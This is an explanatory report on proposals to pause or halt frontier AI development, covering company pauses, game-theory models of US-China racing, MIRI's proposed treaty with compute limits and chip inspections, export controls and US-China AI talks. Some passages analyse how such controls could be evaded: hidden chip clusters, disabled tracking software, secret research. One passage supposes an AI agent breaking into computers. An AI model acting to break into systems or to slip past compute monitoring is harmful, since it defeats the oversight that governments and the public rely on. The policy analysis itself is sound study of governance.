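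Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to stop a training run. WPXI reports that the accord left room for later regulation and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

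Companies have struggled to keep even their promise of access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz says the companies are doing useful things but not giving evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. An evaluator with limited access might not notice if a company resumed training early, which is the main thing outsiders would need to know during a pause.

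### Who gains from a slowdown

Like Andreessen Horowitz, David Sacks suspected that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals. In October 2025, when he was Trump's adviser on AI, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient for Anthropic's opponents and that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere.

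An executive who sincerely supports a restriction can still benefit from it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both support three export control bills, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which would hold back their Chinese competitors.

The waiting period, by contrast, would restrict the leaders most. A developer six months behind could catch up while Anthropic waited to use its newest model. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for such a rule, unless it expected the rule to fail or thought it could get around it.

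The companies answer that they need common rules because whoever shows restraint first is put at a disadvantage. OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing what standards others follow. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. These are good arguments for a law, but they also give each company a reason to do little until one passes.

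### The delays and the pace of progress

METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped work for six weeks of the year would still make 77 percent more progress than in the previous year. Anthropic will not stop completely, because its smaller projects are continuing.

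The same comparison can use the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months, close to several recent estimates, it grows by about 6 percent in 11 days, 8 percent in two weeks and 27 percent in six weeks. By this measure, OpenAI's pauses set it back very little. Anthropic's could mean that its best model in the spring handles noticeably shorter tasks than it otherwise would.

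Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, and he is right about its effect on Anthropic's position. The effect on the field is smaller because, if the nearest competitor is two weeks behind, the delay holds back the best available AI by at most two weeks.

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. Even one year would take almost nine six-week delays, and every other leading developer would have to delay as long.

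## A halt agreed between the United States and China

Congress could order American developers to wait, but not Chinese ones. Opponents of a national slowdown therefore argue that a rival would use the time to catch up and build the dangerous system itself, so the country that stopped would lose its lead without making the world safer. A joint halt would answer this objection if each country believed the other would keep to it.

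### Why both countries might race

An invented example shows what that belief depends on. Two countries each choose whether to halt or race. Let q be the chance that racing causes a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 0.6. If only one races, the racer gets 1 − q on average and the other gets 0.2(1 − q). If both race, each gets 0.6(1 − q).

If a country expects its rival to halt, its expected payoff is 0.6 from halting and 1 − q from racing, where q is the probability of catastrophe, so it gains by racing when q is below 0.4. If it expects its rival to race, its expected payoff is 0.2(1 − q) from halting and 0.6(1 − q) from racing, so racing is three times as good unless catastrophe is certain. Halting alone does not make the country safer, because a catastrophe caused by its rival would harm it too.

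Below 0.4, the two countries have a collective action problem in which both race, although both would do better if they halted together. Above 0.4, a country does best to halt if its rival halts, so mutual restraint can last. But it still does best to race if its rival races, so two governments that are both terrified of the technology could keep building it because neither trusts the other.

Monitoring can help at either level of risk. Suppose a country that catches its rival cheating starts racing at once, so that both end up with 0.6(1 − q). When q is below 0.4, a country does worse by cheating than by halting once the chance of detection exceeds (0.4 − q)/(0.4(1 − q)). When q is above 0.4, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who halts, so a country only needs to believe that the chance of its partner halting is at least 2(1 − q)/(3q).

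| Chance of catastrophe | Both halt | Race alone | Both race | Halt alone | What makes halting pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.18 | An 83% chance of catching a cheat |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A 36% chance of catching a cheat |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 67% confidence that the rival will halt |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 17% confidence that the rival will halt |

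The example treats a catastrophe as no worse than getting nothing, which favors racing. If leaders counted it as a loss of 3, the dividing line would fall from 40 percent to 10 percent. As in Katja Grace's games, though, leaders' choices depend on how large they believe the risk is.

The example also assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause the catastrophe than one. If each racer instead had an independent chance q of causing it, halting would be the better choice once q exceeded two-thirds, even if the rival kept racing.

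### How a race wears away precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would be if none of them halted. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

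Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s and one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to that team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the higher chance of winning gains it ε × se/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

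s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A larger µ means more precautions, because differences in skill then matter more than the small advantage from cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

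| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger, with one exception. They reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

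Ignorance is always safest in this model, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor AI projects, since publishing evidence that a Chinese company is two months behind may make the American leader hurry. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Information that is harmful in an open race could therefore be essential to a halt, because neither side would accept one without knowing what the other was doing.

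The model explains why two or three cautious companies may behave worse together than any of them would alone. It can't be used to predict whether governments would agree to a halt, because no team in the model can decide to stop and the race happens only once.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

In 2003, the Singularity Institute told Bill Hibbard that regulating AI was unnecessary. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its researchers propose some of the strictest AI regulation yet drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what the kind of ban ControlAI campaigns for could contain.

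They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, they think the delay would probably be a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. The two would be the first members of an executive council that could change the rules, and each could run its own checks on the other. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant ones might face sanctions.

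The coalition would then prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power use, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips would be easier to find, because only a few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the earlier tables, 16 H100s would need 18 days to perform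 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

A chip's location does not show how it is being used, so inspectors would also check whether a facility was running old models or training new ones. They would initially need continuous physical access, though Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work. The inspectors, at least, have a precedent in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years.

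The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Self-driving cars and other specialized systems would be exempt. The researchers at MIRI think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, informers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign that someone had done banned research.

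The coalition would first withhold chips and chipmaking machines from countries that refused to join. If one of those countries tried to build a superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy, economic sanctions and, if those failed, other means of disrupting the project. The paper is vague about those other means, but it compares them to past interventions, some of them military, over arms control violations.

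The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, there was broad agreement that their methods worked, and strong protections against misuse were in place.

### What could defeat it

Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge several drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and people would lose some benefits of better AI. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers, though the team thinks a company with its own superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They write that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

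Hidden chips are a serious practical problem. The team argues that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Voluntary declarations would not be enough either, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

About 80 H100s could break the 10^24 FLOP limit in a year while drawing roughly 140 kilowatts, far too little to detect by satellite. Such a model would be well behind today's best, so this cheating might not matter much at first. Ten thousand chips would matter more, since they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. China's Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). If those chips were as fast as H100s, a secret project would need to divert fewer than 2 percent of them. It would still have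 to hide a 17-megawatt building and keep everyone who worked there quiet, which gives an intelligence agency a reasonable chance of finding it.

A country could also quit openly. The agreement lets existing data centers keep operating, so a government with 200,000 chips could expel the inspectors and finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 72 days. Other countries would know immediately but would have little time to respond. The MIRI researchers considered destroying the chips and dismantling the supply chain, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose the milder plan because more people might accept it.

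Better algorithms would undermine the limits more slowly. If they improve threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, nearly half the size of Grok 4's. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress at once. The research ban is meant to prevent both kinds of progress, so the agreement depends on it.

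It would also be the hardest part for governments to enforce. Researchers can work on a whiteboard and describe their work as something else. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons for almost two decades. Defectors eventually exposed the program. The convention had no inspectors, so this case is not a fair test of MIRI's plan, but it shows that a determined state can run a research program of this size in secret for a long time.

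Interviews with researchers will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher's team wanted to stop before anyone had trained a model that could do much of this work, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If Amodei is right that AI is already helping to build its successors, the agreement may need more intrusive checks than those in the 2025 plan. Its supporters had warned that delay could make such checks necessary.

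### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips its companies can sell to China. These rules are the closest existing measure to the chip controls in MIRI's plan, but they are meant to keep China behind, not to stop both countries.

The strength of US chip export controls has varied with American politics. President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later released records of the licenses. Officials approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the tabloid Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia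 Chip Sales* (2026). Not all of the approved chips were necessarily delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. The administration tightened its rules against this on November 16, 2026, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Congress is considering three bills that would go further.

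| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls to their companies if talks fail |

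According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put all three bills into the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades but had not yet voted on this one. The administration gave lawmakers technical advice without endorsing the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

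Nvidia had defeated a similar measure a year earlier, with White House support. That measure would have given American customers first claim on Nvidia's chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. The company had much less influence in November 2026, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues say the scandal increased support in both parties for tighter controls. Beijing called the spying allegation unfounded, but whether or not it was true, these bills gained more support from fear of China than from fear of AI.

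A law on chip tracking could help a later agreement. The chip industry's trade association warned that the required mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced a software requirement for some foreign customers who rent out computing power. The software can show American auditors where Nvidia's chips are. This seems to weaken the technical objection, at least for customers who cooperate. Someone who wants to hide a chip could try to disable the software or disconnect the machine.

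The Chip Security Act would track only chips that leave the United States. It would not cover Huawei's chips or let China check American data centers, and China would have little reason to accept such a one-sided arrangement. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained security backdoors, and Nvidia denied that they did.

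Export controls slow only one side. As long as American companies lead, taking chips away from the companies behind them does not delay the first dangerous system, and it may leave more chips for the leaders. Controls could still make the leaders more careful. In Armstrong's model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. If controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.8, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.5. But if enmity starts at 0.4 and the controls double it along with the lead, safety stays at 0.5.

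The controls may not preserve the lead for long, either. Townhall's writer, a former congressman, compares the three bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei's shipments of AI chips rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. China would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls, so they may explain only part of that growth. Still, the United States can't withhold or track the chips that China makes for itself.

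### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes the same two commitments but uses the term artificial intelligence. Neither account mentions a limit on training.

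An incident channel is hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggested that a likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

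The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterward he said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Such an agreement would go further than the public one of November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

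Even so, an unwritten understanding about weapons does not restrict what anyone builds. The talks belong to the early, confidence-building stage of MIRI's plan. They could help later if they get officials from both countries used to discussing accidents, because a halt would require them to discuss much more sensitive matters. Trade disputes could end the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chip controls remain unresolved and that the trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027, a few weeks after Congress is due to finish the defense bill.

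### Whether China would refuse

China is competing with the United States in AI. Some Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures, and often cheaper, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of leading American models by training on their output. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many companies use the technique. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect more American controls, which they think will push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

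China could be doing all of this to sell cheap models and modernize its army, so it doesn't show that China is racing toward superintelligence in particular. China might also accept a joint halt even though it is competing now. In the invented example, a country that would happily join a halt still races for as long as its rival does.

Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay is the most direct evidence available. Amodei had sought China's cooperation, but he had also asked the United States to keep its chip restrictions because he thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected mainly to the attempt to contain China. They might have responded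 differently to a proposal that restricted both countries equally, or they might have found another reason to decline.

Chinese leaders talk about the danger of AI. Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must always remain under human control (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*), and he has proposed an international framework for governing it. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the head of China's Ministry of State Security calling for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Such statements are easy to make, and a government that wants more control over its own companies would make them anyway. They are still better evidence of interest in an agreement than anything Trump has said.

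Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he described efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. In Shenzhen he said AI had some bad elements that people had to watch, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

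China might have more to gain from a halt than the United States, because it is behind. A halt would end the risk that an American company builds a superintelligence first. It would also end the American lead, which MIRI's researchers count as a drawback. But McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a government that expects to win soon has less reason to stop. China would also want to know whether a halt would leave it with permanently fewer chips. An American offer to relax export controls in return for inspections might persuade it, although Congress is about to make such an offer harder.

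Neither government is known to have proposed a verified halt to the other, so the claim that China would refuse one is untested. An American proposal would have to come from the president, because Congress cannot negotiate treaties. The Senate would then have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote. Unless Trump changes his mind, an American proposal will probably have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029.
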